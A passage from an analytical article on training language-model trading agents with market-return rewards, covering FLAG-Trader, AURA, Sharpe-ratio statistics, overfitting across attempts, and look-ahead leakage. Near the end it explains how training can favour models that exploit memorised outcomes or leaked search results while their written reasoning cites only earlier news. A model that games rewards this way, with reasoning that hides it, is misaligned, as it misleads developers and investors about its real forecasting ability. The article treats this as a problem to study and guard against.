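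The undiscounted sum of these rewards is the Sharpe ratio for the whole period minus the first one. But the rewards shrink over time. The new return is a tenth of the record on day 10 and a hundredth on day 100, so the same good trade gets roughly a tenth of the reward on day 100. The differential Sharpe ratio avoids this because $\eta$ stays constant.

Xiong and colleagues used SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million weights. They froze its lower layers, trained the upper ones with PPO, and replaced its text output with two small networks. One gives the probabilities of the three actions. The other, the critic, estimates future rewards, so a trade can get credit for a gain that arrives days later. The model makes just one decision a day and writes no reasoning before it acts.

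The test ran from October 2020 to May 2021 for the stocks and from April to November 2023 for Bitcoin. The table gives cumulative returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets.

| Asset | Buy and hold | FLAG-Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15.3% (1.04) | 20.1% (1.37) |
| Johnson & Johnson | 13.9% (1.34) | 33.7% (3.34) |
| Universal (UVV) | 36.6% (2.11) | 46.8% (1.46) |
| Honeywell | 33.3% (2.35) | 34.3% (2.43) |
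| Tesla | 39.2% (0.87) | 50.4% (1.36) |
| Bitcoin | 21.8% (0.68) | 45.5% (1.73) |

FLAG-Trader earned more than buying and holding on all six assets and had a higher Sharpe ratio on five. Xiong and colleagues also compared it with much larger models that they prompted to trade but didn't train. It had the highest return on three assets, but on each of the other three, at least one prompted model earned more.

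The Universal result is doubtful. FLAG-Trader's reported annual volatility was 67.8%, compared with 29.3% for the stock. A trader who is always either fully invested or in cash can't be more than twice as volatile as the stock, so either the figure or the description of the trades must be wrong.

All six assets also rose during the test, and the results don't include an untrained SmolLM2 or one trained on plain profit. The results suggest that a very small model can learn to trade from this kind of reward, but not that the Sharpe-based reward was the reason.

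### GRPO in a running portfolio

GRPO is harder to use here because it compares several answers to the same input. If six rollouts make different trades on Monday, they start Tuesday with different portfolios and no longer share an input. Li avoided this by training on single days with invented portfolios, each with its own cash and holdings. The reward compares the account's value five trading days later with what it would have been if the model had done nothing.

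Under this reward, doing nothing always earns zero, and the model gets no credit for gains on shares it already owned. That avoids AlphaQuanter's problem of penalizing a model for holding a rising stock. But the reward ignores everything after the fifth day, including later opportunities the model can't take because it has spent its cash. A developer could instead compare complete 100-day trading histories that start from the same portfolio. Each history would require 100 generated decisions, and all 100 decisions would share one score.

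Li tested the models on five stocks over consecutive days from November 2025 to March 2026. Training raised the average return of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 1.2% to 2.0%, while buying and holding earned 3.1%. The simulator rejected more than two-thirds of the trained model's decisions, often because the orders cost more than the available cash. A version that always traded its full position earned 3.2%, but with a lower Sharpe ratio than buying and holding.

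### AURA: one forecast after many searches

Training Guo and colleagues' AURA models raises the problem of sharing one reward among many steps. For a given S&P 500 stock, date and horizon, the model can use eleven tools to look up prices, technical indicators, rankings against other stocks, market conditions and news from a collection of 2.1 million articles. The tools return only what was available on that date. The model then submits a single forecast, which is scored on direction and size.

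The 3,807 training tasks have decision dates from February 2011 to December 2023. They cover 500 stocks, with about eight tasks per stock over 13 years, so the periods for any one stock seldom overlap. The 396 test tasks have decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026.

Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on demonstrations from a teacher model, which was given the actual return and wrote an investigation leading to it. The researchers removed demonstrations that revealed future information or contained poor reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 with these demonstrations, compared with 32.1 when the teacher wasn't given the returns.

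These demonstrations taught the model to investigate at length. Its typical number of tool calls rose from 4 to 19, and 36% of its investigations no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A rollout that ran out of room got no reward for its forecast, so training could penalize a sound investigation for its length. Guo and colleagues added a tool that lets the model replace chosen parts of its history with a summary, and a penalty of 0.1 for filling more than 70% of the window. The full training procedure reached 47.0 with summarizing and 42.1 without it.

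### A critic at every turn

GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage. Guo and colleagues instead trained a critic that predicts the remaining reward at each turn, meaning each point at which the model writes something and either calls a tool or answers. If $c_t$ is the text in front of the model at turn $t$, $G_t$ the reward from then on and $V$ the critic's prediction, the advantage is

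$$A_t = G_t - V(c_t).$$

Suppose a forecast scores 0.6, and the critic predicted 0.35 before the first search and 0.55 before the last. Ignoring discounting and penalties, the first search gets an advantage of +0.25 and the last gets +0.05, because a good score was already likely before the last search. A useless search in a successful rollout can get credit, but such errors should average out over many rollouts.

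The table shows the smaller model's score with different baselines, and the training cost relative to GRPO.

| Baseline | Score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 40.7 | – |
| GRPO | 41.4 | 1 |
| PPO without a critic | 42.0 | 1 |
| PPO, one prediction per rollout | 43.6 | 1.05 |
| PPO, one prediction per token | 46.4 | 1.8 |
| PPO, one prediction per turn | 47.0 | 1.1 |

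Moving from one prediction per rollout to one per turn accounted for 3.4 of the 6.3 points gained from reinforcement learning. GRPO's score stayed between 40.7 and 41.6 throughout, while the score with the turn-level critic rose at every checkpoint.

The critic explained 8% of the variation in later reward in the first third of a rollout, 21% in the middle third and 37% in the last third. The reward depends on the size of the forecast as well as on the market, and late in a rollout the critic can probably predict when the forecast will be too small to score well. The 37% is therefore not the share of variation in stock returns that was predictable. Guo and colleagues had also chosen tasks with unusually predictable outcomes.

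That choice may have helped the critic beat GRPO. If a stock falls despite good news and every rollout forecast a rise, all of them score zero and GRPO makes no change. A critic that predicted a score of 0.4 gives each final forecast an advantage of −0.4, so training discourages reasoning that was sound but unlucky. Such tasks were mostly missing from the training data. On unselected tasks, market luck would affect training with the critic more, and the critic's lead over GRPO could be smaller. The comparison also omits GRPO without division by the standard deviation, a version that might have done better.

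### What the market reward added

Most of AURA's total gain came from better agreement on size, which came mainly from the demonstrations. Applying Guo and colleagues' method to each stage separately makes the market reward look better. For the smaller model, better direction added 1.6 points during the demonstrations and 2.3 during reinforcement learning. For the 30-billion-weight model, it added 2.3 and 3.9. Size still accounted for 63% of the smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning and 53% of the larger model's.

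Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct directions from 68.4% to 72.1% for the smaller model and from 72.4% to 78.3% for the larger one. That is about 15 and 23 more correct answers out of 396 tasks.

Reinforcement learning also made the smaller model's number of tool calls vary more with task difficulty. After training on the demonstrations, the model made 16 to 21 calls per task, depending on difficulty. After reinforcement learning, it made 11 on easy tasks and 24 on hard ones.

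Guo and colleagues also checked whether training had improved searching or interpretation more. The untrained model scored 23.1 with the evidence it had found itself and 31.2 with the evidence the trained model had found. The trained model scored 44.6 with that same evidence. Interpretation therefore contributed more than searching, although part of its contribution is just the trained model's tendency to make larger forecasts.

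### Tasks selected by their outcome

AURA's main test includes only tasks whose outcome agreed with the evidence available on the decision date, and Guo and colleagues filtered the training tasks the same way. The forecasting model's questions were therefore selected partly on the basis of their outcomes, although the model was never shown those outcomes.

Suppose good news precedes a rise on 52 dates out of 100. The screen keeps those 52 and rejects the 48 on which the price fell. A model that always forecasts a rise after good news is right on every remaining date, though it would be right only 52% of the time in practice. If the price had risen on only 40 dates, the screen would have kept fewer examples, but they would look the same.

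Screening the examples makes training easier because it removes most of the noise, which helps explain how a few thousand tasks could be enough. But it also changes what the model can learn. The screen depends on somebody's view of what the evidence implies, and returns only determine which examples are kept, so the model learns that view. It can't learn how often good news misleads investors, or whether the market tends to overreact to a certain kind of news, because the screen has removed the examples that would show it.

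For the last test period, March to June 2026, Guo and colleagues also reported scores on all 412 candidate tasks, of which 130 had passed the screen. The scores on the 282 rejected tasks can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Forecaster | Passed the screen | Rejected | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion weights | 54.23 | 26.4 | 35.17 |
| Momentum rule | 42.48 | 21.8 | 28.33 |
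| GPT-5.6 | 38.61 | 21.0 | 26.55 |
| AURA, 8 billion weights | 46.52 | 16.4 | 25.91 |

The smaller model's 16.4 is well below the 28.3 that its forecasts scored on the main test after the researchers shuffled them among tasks. It probably got the direction wrong on most rejected tasks, as one would expect from a model that follows the evidence even when it is misleading. On all candidates together, it still trailed the momentum rule.

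The larger model's lead of nearly seven points over momentum is better evidence of forecasting ability. If the 412 outcomes were independent, chance would typically move each score by about two points. The real variation is larger because the tasks come from the same four months and are affected by the same market movements. The reported scores on all candidates also don't separate the direction of a price move from its size, so much of the 35.17 may reflect knowledge of each stock's volatility.

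Screening the demonstration tasks raised the smaller model's score from 34.4 to 40.7, but Guo and colleagues measured this on test tasks that had passed the same kind of screen. Investors can't apply the screen because it requires knowing the outcome, so testing both versions on all candidate tasks would show whether the selection helps with questions investors would face. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure trading profit, so it is unknown whether a portfolio based on AURA's forecasts would have beaten the index after costs.

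## Telling skill from luck and from payment for risk

A portfolio may beat the index after costs because of skill, luck, or taking more risk than the index. A reward based on realized returns does not distinguish between these causes.

### Three parts of a return

Skill, in this context, is an edge that would recur on fresh outcomes, and luck is the part of a result that would not. Payment for risk is return that a portfolio earns by bearing an exposure anyone could buy, such as the ups and downs of an index fund. That payment also recurs on average, so skill has to mean what is left after subtracting it. The usual way to do this is a regression of the portfolio's return $R_p$ on the market's return $R_m$, both measured above the risk-free rate $R_f$:

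$$R_p - R_f = \alpha + \beta\,(R_m - R_f) + \varepsilon.$$

The portfolio's beta, $\beta$, is how far it tends to move when the market moves 1%. Alpha estimates skill, and $\varepsilon$ is the portfolio's own luck. (The market term contains luck too. If investors expected the market to rise 6% and it rose 10%, the other 4% was a surprise.)

A sound trade can lose money. The example stock that rises 5% with probability 0.55 and falls 5% otherwise has an expected return of 0.5%. If this edge comes from good analysis and not from exposure to the market, a 5% gain consists of 0.5% skill and 4.5% luck, while a 5% loss consists of 0.5% skill and −5.5% luck. The skill is the same in both cases, and a reward computed from one outcome can't separate it from luck.

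A stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 15% when the market rises 10%, an excess return of 5% over the index. Ignoring interest, its alpha is zero, because anyone could have got the same 15% by borrowing an amount equal to half their capital and putting everything into an index fund. When the market falls 10%, the same stock has an excess return of −5%. A model trained on excess returns from a year when the market rises therefore learns to pick high-beta stocks. This could matter for the Chinese portfolio model of Sun and colleagues, which gained about twice as much as the index. A portfolio with a beta of 2.1 would have gained as much without any stock picking, and the model's lower Sharpe ratio doesn't rule out that explanation.

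What counts as skill rather than payment for risk also changes over time. Buying shares that have recently done well was once a discovery, but low-fee funds now follow that rule. How much of a return can count as skill therefore depends on which exposures are subtracted.

### How long a record has to be

An amateur's trading bot, described in the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, gained about 7% in 30 days on a simulated account, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%. The account fell by as much as 22% during that time, after its owner pushed the bot towards riskier trades. A lead of 2.5 percentage points over one month could easily be chance for an account that volatile, and the owner said that "dumb luck" could do the same.

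The t-statistic makes this judgement precise. It divides an estimate by its standard error, and a value of about 2 is the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the standard error of a Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normally distributed, an annual ratio $SR$ that someone measures over $y$ years, with $q$ returns a year, has

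$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + SR^2/(2q)}{y}}, \qquad t \approx SR\,\sqrt{y}.$$

With daily returns, the term $SR^2/(2q)$ is tiny, so the second formula leaves it out. Trading every minute instead of every day barely helps distinguish skill from luck, because that depends on the number of years.

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about what an investor might hope for from the whole stock market, needs 16 years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Even then, its actual t-statistic falls below 2 half the time, and an 80% chance of reaching 2 takes about 32 years. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 reaches the same expected t-statistic in one year, but few strategies are that good.

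Trading-R1's best Sharpe ratio, 2.72 on Nvidia, covers three months. Its t-statistic is 2.72 × √0.25, or about 1.4. The paper's text gives the ratio as 1.88; if that is correct, the t-statistic is about 0.9. The model's ratios on the six test assets were all positive and averaged 1.6. Together they are better evidence than any one ratio. If the six results were independent, their average would be almost two standard errors above zero. But the assets are five large technology companies and an index fund that holds all five. If each pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be only about one standard error above zero.

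FinSMART does much better on this test. Its ratio of 1.97 before trading costs, over roughly two and a half years, gives a t-statistic of 3.1, which luck alone would rarely produce in a single attempt.

Lo also showed that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12, the usual way to annualize it, is wrong when one month's return is correlated with the next. When gains tend to follow gains, annual returns vary more than they would if months were independent, so the true annual ratio is lower. The overstatement is about a third when the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.3, and it was as much as 65% for a hedge fund in Lo's sample. Overlapping reward periods cause a similar error. If a policy holds one position all year and is scored every day on a ten-day return, treating the scores as independent makes the t-statistic about three times too large.

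### A seller of crash insurance

Some strategies usually earn a little but occasionally lose a lot. The classic example is selling options that insure against a market crash. Suppose the seller earns 1% of capital in a normal month, give or take 1%, and loses 20% in a crash month. If each month has a 2% chance of a crash, the expected return is 0.98 × 1% − 0.02 × 20% = 0.58% a month. This return is payment for risk, because other investors could sell the same insurance.

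The chance of five years without a crash is 30%. A seller with that luck has a measured Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 and a t-statistic of nearly 8, although the true ratio is 0.65. If a crash cost 60% instead of 20%, the expected return would fall to −0.22% a month, and the seller would lose money in the long run. The five-year record would still be the same, because it doesn't contain a crash.

There is a correction for lopsided returns. Slides from QWAFAFEW (2017), a society for quantitative investors, give a formula that Mertens derived in 2002. For a Sharpe ratio per period, measured over $n$ periods, it can be written as

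$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}\,SR^2}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the skewness of the returns (negative when the extreme moves are mostly losses) and $k$ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme moves are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. With the true skewness and kurtosis of the first insurance seller, the standard error is about 1.6 times as large as under a normal distribution. An expected t-statistic of 2 then takes 23 years instead of under 10.

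But the correction can only use the skewness in the record, and the five lucky years have none. The regression on market returns fails for the same reason. Without a crash in the data, the seller appears to have a beta of about zero and a large alpha. Someone who knows what the strategy holds can see the danger, so reading the trades is more useful here than any statistic.

If the training years contain no crash, selling options that insure against one earns a positive reward almost every month, and the rewards don't reflect the losses a crash would bring. The models in this literature mostly trade shares and can't sell options, but buying more after every fall can also produce many small gains and a rare, very large loss.

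### The best of many attempts

All of these tests assume that somebody tried one strategy. Developers try many and usually report the best. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated what luck alone gives in that case. If $N$ independent strategies have no skill, the best of them is expected to stand

$$m_N \approx (1-c)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right) + c\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

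standard errors above zero. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, $c$ is about 0.577 and $e$ about 2.718. The table converts this into the annual Sharpe ratio to expect from the best of $N$ worthless strategies.

| Attempts | Standard errors above zero | 3-month test | 1-year test | 5-year test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
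| 100 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 600 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Bailey and colleagues advise trying at most 45 independent versions of a strategy on five years of data, because trying more almost guarantees finding a worthless one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. On a three-month test, two attempts are enough to produce one. A separate test period doesn't solve the problem if the developer picks the version that does best in it.

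For a language model, the attempts include random seeds, saved checkpoints, variants of the reward formula and changes to the prompt. Five seeds, ten checkpoints, four rewards and three prompts make 600 combinations. Most of them are nearly the same model, so they count as far fewer than 600 independent attempts, but certainly more than one. AlphaQuanter's three cut-offs for a large move also count as attempts, and the paper reports all three, so readers can allow for the choice.

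Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test that also corrects for returns that aren't normally distributed. It compares the reported ratio with the one that luck would give the best attempt:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{SR - SR_0}{SE}\right), \qquad SR_0 = \sigma_{SR}\, m_N.$$

$SE$ is essentially the standard error from the insurance example, $\sigma_{SR}$ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. For example, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 over one year, and a standard error of 1, scores 0.98 if it was the only attempt. It scores 0.67 if it was the best of ten attempts whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.30 if it was the best of 100 such attempts.

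The calculation requires a record of every attempt, including the failures. An encyclopedia article, *Deflated Sharpe ratio*, describes handling similar attempts by grouping the strategies whose daily returns move together and using the number of groups as $N$. Harvey (2013) proposed a different correction for the same problem, a "haircut" that reduces any reported ratio.

The chance that a strategy has skill depends on how rare skill is as well as on the strategy's deflated ratio, so a ratio of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this misreading among five common errors. Suppose one strategy in 20 has skill, and a test detects half of those while wrongly passing 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 strategies, 25 skilled and about 48 unskilled ones pass, so only about a third of those that pass have skill.

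Trading-R1's results allow a rough version of this check. The best of six strategies with no skill would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 over three months, close to Trading-R1's best result of 2.72, on Nvidia. Xiao and colleagues also report ratios for 12 other models on the same assets. All 78 ratios together have a standard deviation of 1.3, while the ratios of independent strategies with no skill would have a standard deviation of 2 over three months. Chance could therefore explain both the best result and the differences between the models.

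More seeds would not have fixed this, because every seed faces the same market history. Suppose a strategy's annual return has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points from market luck and 5 from the choice of seed. The return from one seed then has a standard error of √(15² + 5²) = 15.8 points, and the average over ten seeds has one of √(15² + 5²/10) = 15.1. Extra seeds help show whether the training procedure is reliable, but they give little evidence about whether the strategy would work in a different market history.

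A developer can avoid most of the problem by fixing a model in advance and testing it on data that arrives later. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on new data six months later. That rules out picking the best attempt afterwards, but six months is a short test. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 0.35 over that period. Live contests such as Alpha Arena, in which language models traded real money for a few weeks, are even shorter.

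### Testing a whole population

It can be easier to show that some strategies in a group have skill than to say which ones. If 100 independent strategies have no skill, about five should pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. If 15 pass, probably around ten have some skill, but the test doesn't show which ones.

Real strategies aren't independent, so the 15 may have shared the same luck. Fama and French (2010) accounted for shared luck among US mutual funds in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. They estimated each fund's alpha by regression and subtracted it from the fund's returns to create imaginary funds with the same risks but no skill. Then they drew months at random, using the same months for every fund to preserve the luck the funds shared, and estimated the alphas again. They repeated this 10,000 times to see how good the best funds and how bad the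 worst would look if nobody had any skill.

Skill was rare among the real funds, and fees used up most of it. Few funds did well enough to suggest that they could cover their costs. When Fama and French added expenses back to returns, they found signs that the very best funds had skill and that the very worst did harm.

The same procedure would suit language models. A developer with 50 trained versions could treat each as a fund, remove its alpha, and resample the test dates for all 50 together. The set would have to include the versions that failed, which published papers seldom describe. Resampling only reuses days from the test period, so if that period had no crash, the results can't show how the models would perform in one.

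### Ten models in the Chinese market

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of accounting to ten commercial language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were prompted, not trained on returns, so the results don't directly test market rewards, but they do show how little of a good-looking return can come from stock picking.

Each model managed a portfolio of shares from the CSI 300 index from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. It could look up prices, trading volumes and measures computed from them, but could not see company names or dates. It paid 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell. Five of the ten models beat the index, which gained 36.9%.

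To find out why, Zhu and colleagues explained each day's stock returns with a common movement and nine styles, such as recent momentum, volatility and how easily a share trades:

$$r_{i,t} = f_{0,t} + \sum_{k=1}^{9} x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $x_{i,k,t-1}$ is stock $i$'s exposure to style $k$ on day $t-1$, $\lambda_{k,t}$ is the style's return on day $t$, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the rest of the stock's return. A portfolio's stock-picking alpha is the sum of the $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ terms, weighted by its holdings. The last column below, which isn't in the paper, is an estimate of trading costs based on the fees and how much each model traded. All figures are percentages over the whole period.

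| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock picking | Estimated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | 0.2 | 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 9 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 | 5 |
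| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.3 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 | 22 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | 18 |

The parts don't add up to the total return, mainly because the total is compounded and the parts seem to be plain sums. Compounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.5, whose parts sum to 36.9 while its total is 61.3. The total is a median over several runs and the parts are averages, so one bad run may be the reason.

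All ten models made money from the market and from styles, including those that lost money overall. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive stock-picking alpha, and it was barely above zero. The language models favoured volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, and their largest tilt was towards shares that tended to rise during the trading day. Such tilts earned between 12 and 29 percentage points. These gains didn't come from knowledge of individual companies, but it is unclear whether they were payment for risk or the result of a lucky two years for those styles.

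The negative alphas make the models' stock picks look worse than they were, because they seem to include trading costs. The components of each portfolio's return add up to roughly what it earned after costs. Adding the estimated costs back would give Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus alphas of 6 or 7 points but leave Kimi-K2.6 at about −59, so heavy trading explains only part of the worst results.

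Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for these alphas. If the part of a portfolio's return that comes from stock picking varied by 10% a year, luck would typically move its total by 15 points over the test. An alpha of 0.2 could then reflect no skill, slightly harmful choices, or skill that adds a useful 3% a year. Qwen3.6-Plus, the best performer, had an information ratio of 0.48 (the average daily lead over the index divided by the volatility of that lead, annualized), which gives a t-statistic of 0.7. That ratio may be too low, since it implies that the lead was more volatile than the portfolio itself, which would be strange for a portfolio of shares from the same index. But doubling the ratio would raise the t-statistic only to 1.4, which is below the 1.6 expected from the best of ten strategies with no skill.

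Fourteen of 18 conventional machine-learning models in the same test also beat the index. They all used the same nine inputs and favoured low-volatility shares with rising prices, so their results are closer to one success than to 14 independent ones.

The investment writer Joachim Klement (2026) titled his post on the study *AI cannot pick stocks* and called the alphas of the weakest models catastrophic. The title goes further than the evidence, because the models had no news, company accounts or analyst reports, which a language model should be best at using. The study does show that a model can beat the index by 20 or even 48 points over two years with no measurable stock-picking skill.

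### Lucky reasoning in the training data

Luck affects training as well as testing. Suppose a forecaster knows the answer in 6% of cases and guesses up or down in the rest. It is right in 6% + 47% = 53% of cases, which would be a very good record in the stock market. But 47 of every 53 correct calls, or 89%, were guesses. In general, if the forecaster knows a share $k$ of the answers, the lucky share of its correct calls is

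$$\frac{1-k}{1+k}.$$

A forecaster that is right 51% of the time makes about 96 wrong forecasts for every 100 right ones. At 90% accuracy, which is realistic for many mathematics problems, there are about 11 wrong answers for every 100 right ones.

This is a problem for any developer who keeps successful rollouts and trains the model to imitate them. Most of the kept examples in finance would be lucky guesses with persuasive arguments attached, whereas in mathematics most contain reasoning that really led to the answer. Trading-R1's last stage fine-tunes the model on its own outputs that got the direction right. In the backtest, the model was right on an average of 62% of its trades. Even if that accuracy held up, 62% of the correct calls would be luck, assuming guesses were right half the time. In a rising market, an optimistic guess is right more than half the time, so the kept examples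 would also be mostly optimistic.

Selecting successful rollouts raises the share of informed reasoning from 6% to 11%, and a second round on fresh outcomes would raise it to 20%. This works only if some rollouts are better informed than others. If the model instead has a 53% chance of being right on every call, the kept arguments are no better than the discarded ones.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here over imitating only the successes, because it also uses the failures. If 100 rollouts on separate dates are rewarded with +1 for a correct call and −1 for a wrong one, and six of them are informed, those six earn +6 in total. The other 94 are guesses, and their rewards of about +47 and −47 cancel out. Imitating the successes would copy all of the roughly 47 lucky guesses along with the six informed calls.

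### When luck cancels

The best reply to the worry about luck is that a bad argument that wins today loses tomorrow, so over enough outcomes only good reasoning gains. This is correct, but it takes many outcomes. The 94 guesses typically add up to about 10 above or below zero, which is more than the 6 that the informed rollouts earn. With an edge this small, it takes about 1,000 outcomes before the informed total is twice the typical total from guessing.

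Those outcomes have to be independent, so extra rollouts on the same date and repeated passes through the same data don't count. Training also compares many habits of reasoning at once, so it is a search like those in the table of attempts. Among 100 useless habits, the luckiest is expected to look 2.5 standard errors better than it is. An informed habit with the 6% edge needs about 1,700 outcomes of its own to match that.

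For luck to cancel out, it also has to be unrelated to the kind of argument the model makes, and it isn't when one industry booms throughout the training period. Many of the companies Trading-R1 used were linked to AI and did well in 2024 and 2025. Adding more years might have cancelled that luck, but adding more stocks from the same industry and months would not have.

Payment for risk does not average out over many trades, because it is positive on average in every period. If the market earns 6% a year above the risk-free rate, buying an average stock and holding it for ten trading days earns about 0.24% above that rate on average, with no skill. Subtracting the index return removes this gain for a stock with a beta of 1 but leaves about 0.12% for a stock with a beta of 1.5. More training data only makes the model learn more reliably to buy high-beta stocks.

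A developer has to remove this part in the reward formula. The simplest way is to subtract beta times the index return instead of the index return, with beta estimated from prices before the decision. A more thorough way is to reward the remainder $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ from the regression of Zhu and colleagues, added up over the horizon, so that a model earns nothing from the market or the nine styles. With the first method, underestimating beta by 0.3 leaves 3 percentage points of unearned reward when the market rises 10%. The second gives no credit to a model that can tell when a style is about to do well. Neither formula can remove payment for a risk that hasn't yet shown up in prices, so the seller of crash insurance would still collect the full reward until the crash.

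## When the model already knows what the market did

A market return signal can reward a model for remembering what happened, even after a developer subtracts market and style returns. Suppose a developer trains a model on past dates and asks it to forecast Nvidia's share price from the news of January 2023. If the model's original training text runs to 2024, it includes many articles about how far Nvidia rose in 2023. The model can then earn the reward by remembering the rise, regardless of the January news. This is look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the decision date reaches the model through its training data or its inputs.

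Leakage makes a model look better than it is in a test, and in training it also changes what the model learns. Suppose rollouts that rely on memory get the direction right on 90% of dates, and those that rely on analysis get it right on 52%. With a reward of +1 or −1, memory earns 0.80 on average and analysis earns 0.04, so training favours memory about 20 times as strongly. Adding more past dates would average out luck, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because memory earns reward on every date it covers, even though it is no help in live trading.

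Even a vague memory of what the market did can raise a model's accuracy. Suppose a model remembers only that a stock doubled in a certain year. If the stock's daily volatility was 2.5% and its returns were roughly normal, answering "buy" on a random date that year would be right 54% of the time over one day, 64% over ten days and 96% over 126 days. By comparison, good monthly forecasts are right about 52% of the time. Long horizons are therefore much more exposed to leakage than short ones. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the leakage, because the model can give good news more weight than bad while citing only articles from before the decision date.

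### How the future gets in

A model most often learns what the market did from the text it was trained on before any financial training. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for this text, but the date is approximate. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites models that gave specific information about events after their stated cutoffs. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can also end months before the date its vendor reports.

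Retrieved documents can also reveal what the market did. A live search engine may return a page that was edited after the decision date but still carries its original date. Reinforcement learning makes this worse for a model that chooses its own searches, because searches that find later information improve its forecasts, so training makes those searches more frequent.

Leakage can also come from a teacher model that writes training examples after seeing the outcome, as the teacher for the AURA forecasting models did. Guo and colleagues removed 512 of the teacher's 4,420 investigations (11.6%) because they contained future information, and another 277 for unreasonable forecasting. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 when trained to imitate the filtered examples and 36.5 when trained to imitate the unfiltered ones.

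Filtering can remove a sentence about next month's profit warning, but a teacher model that was told the stock fell can still pick out the one worrying article among twenty. Guo and colleagues also tested a teacher without hindsight. Training on all its investigations gave a validation score of 34.1, and training on only those with correct forecasts gave 39.6. The teacher with hindsight reached 42.4 after filtering, so most of the improvement over 34.1 was available without showing the teacher the outcome.

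Finally, a developer may train the model on dates later than the test period. The same problem can occur within training if the program shuffles the dates, because a model that has just learned from 2020 returns may next be asked about 2018.

### What a model remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past prices, giving it only the date and the name of the index or stock. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023. They recorded the average error and how often the answer implied the right direction of change since the previous day (for the index) or month (for stocks).

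| Price requested | Error before cutoff | Error after | Direction before | Direction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily | 0.6% | 16.9% | 81% | 46% |
| Largest fifth of stocks, monthly | 3.2% | 27.3% | 80% | 46% |
| Smallest fifth of stocks, monthly | 15.2% | 97.8% | 49% | 30% |

The "before" figures start in 1990 for the index and 2014 for the stocks. GPT-4o's recall was far better for large companies than for small ones, and better for recent years than for distant ones. This is a problem for trading models because their developers often choose a few large technology companies and the last few years.

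In another version, the prompt included the previous two months' prices. The predicted direction was then right 72% to 76% of the time for every size group after the cutoff, about the same as before it. Nobody forecasts monthly stock returns that well, so that measure probably contains an error. The results without the extra prices are the safer evidence.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no test on dates before the cutoff can separate memory from skill. A correct forecast could come from either. If the model fails to recall a price, the price may still be stored in its weights, and a different prompt might retrieve it.

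### Whether memory makes money

Early evidence suggested that leakage might not help a trader. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated buying the stock after good news and shorting it after bad news. They then repeated the test with the names of companies and their products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

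Hiding company names in the headlines raised the average daily return between January 2015 and September 2021, when the model's training text ended. The return rose from 0.25% to 0.31% on headlines collected from the web, and from 0.11% to 0.14% on Reuters headlines about S&P 500 companies. Glasserman and Lin had expected the names to help, since they let the model use what it remembered. They concluded that general knowledge of a company interferes with how the model reads the headline, and called this the distraction effect.

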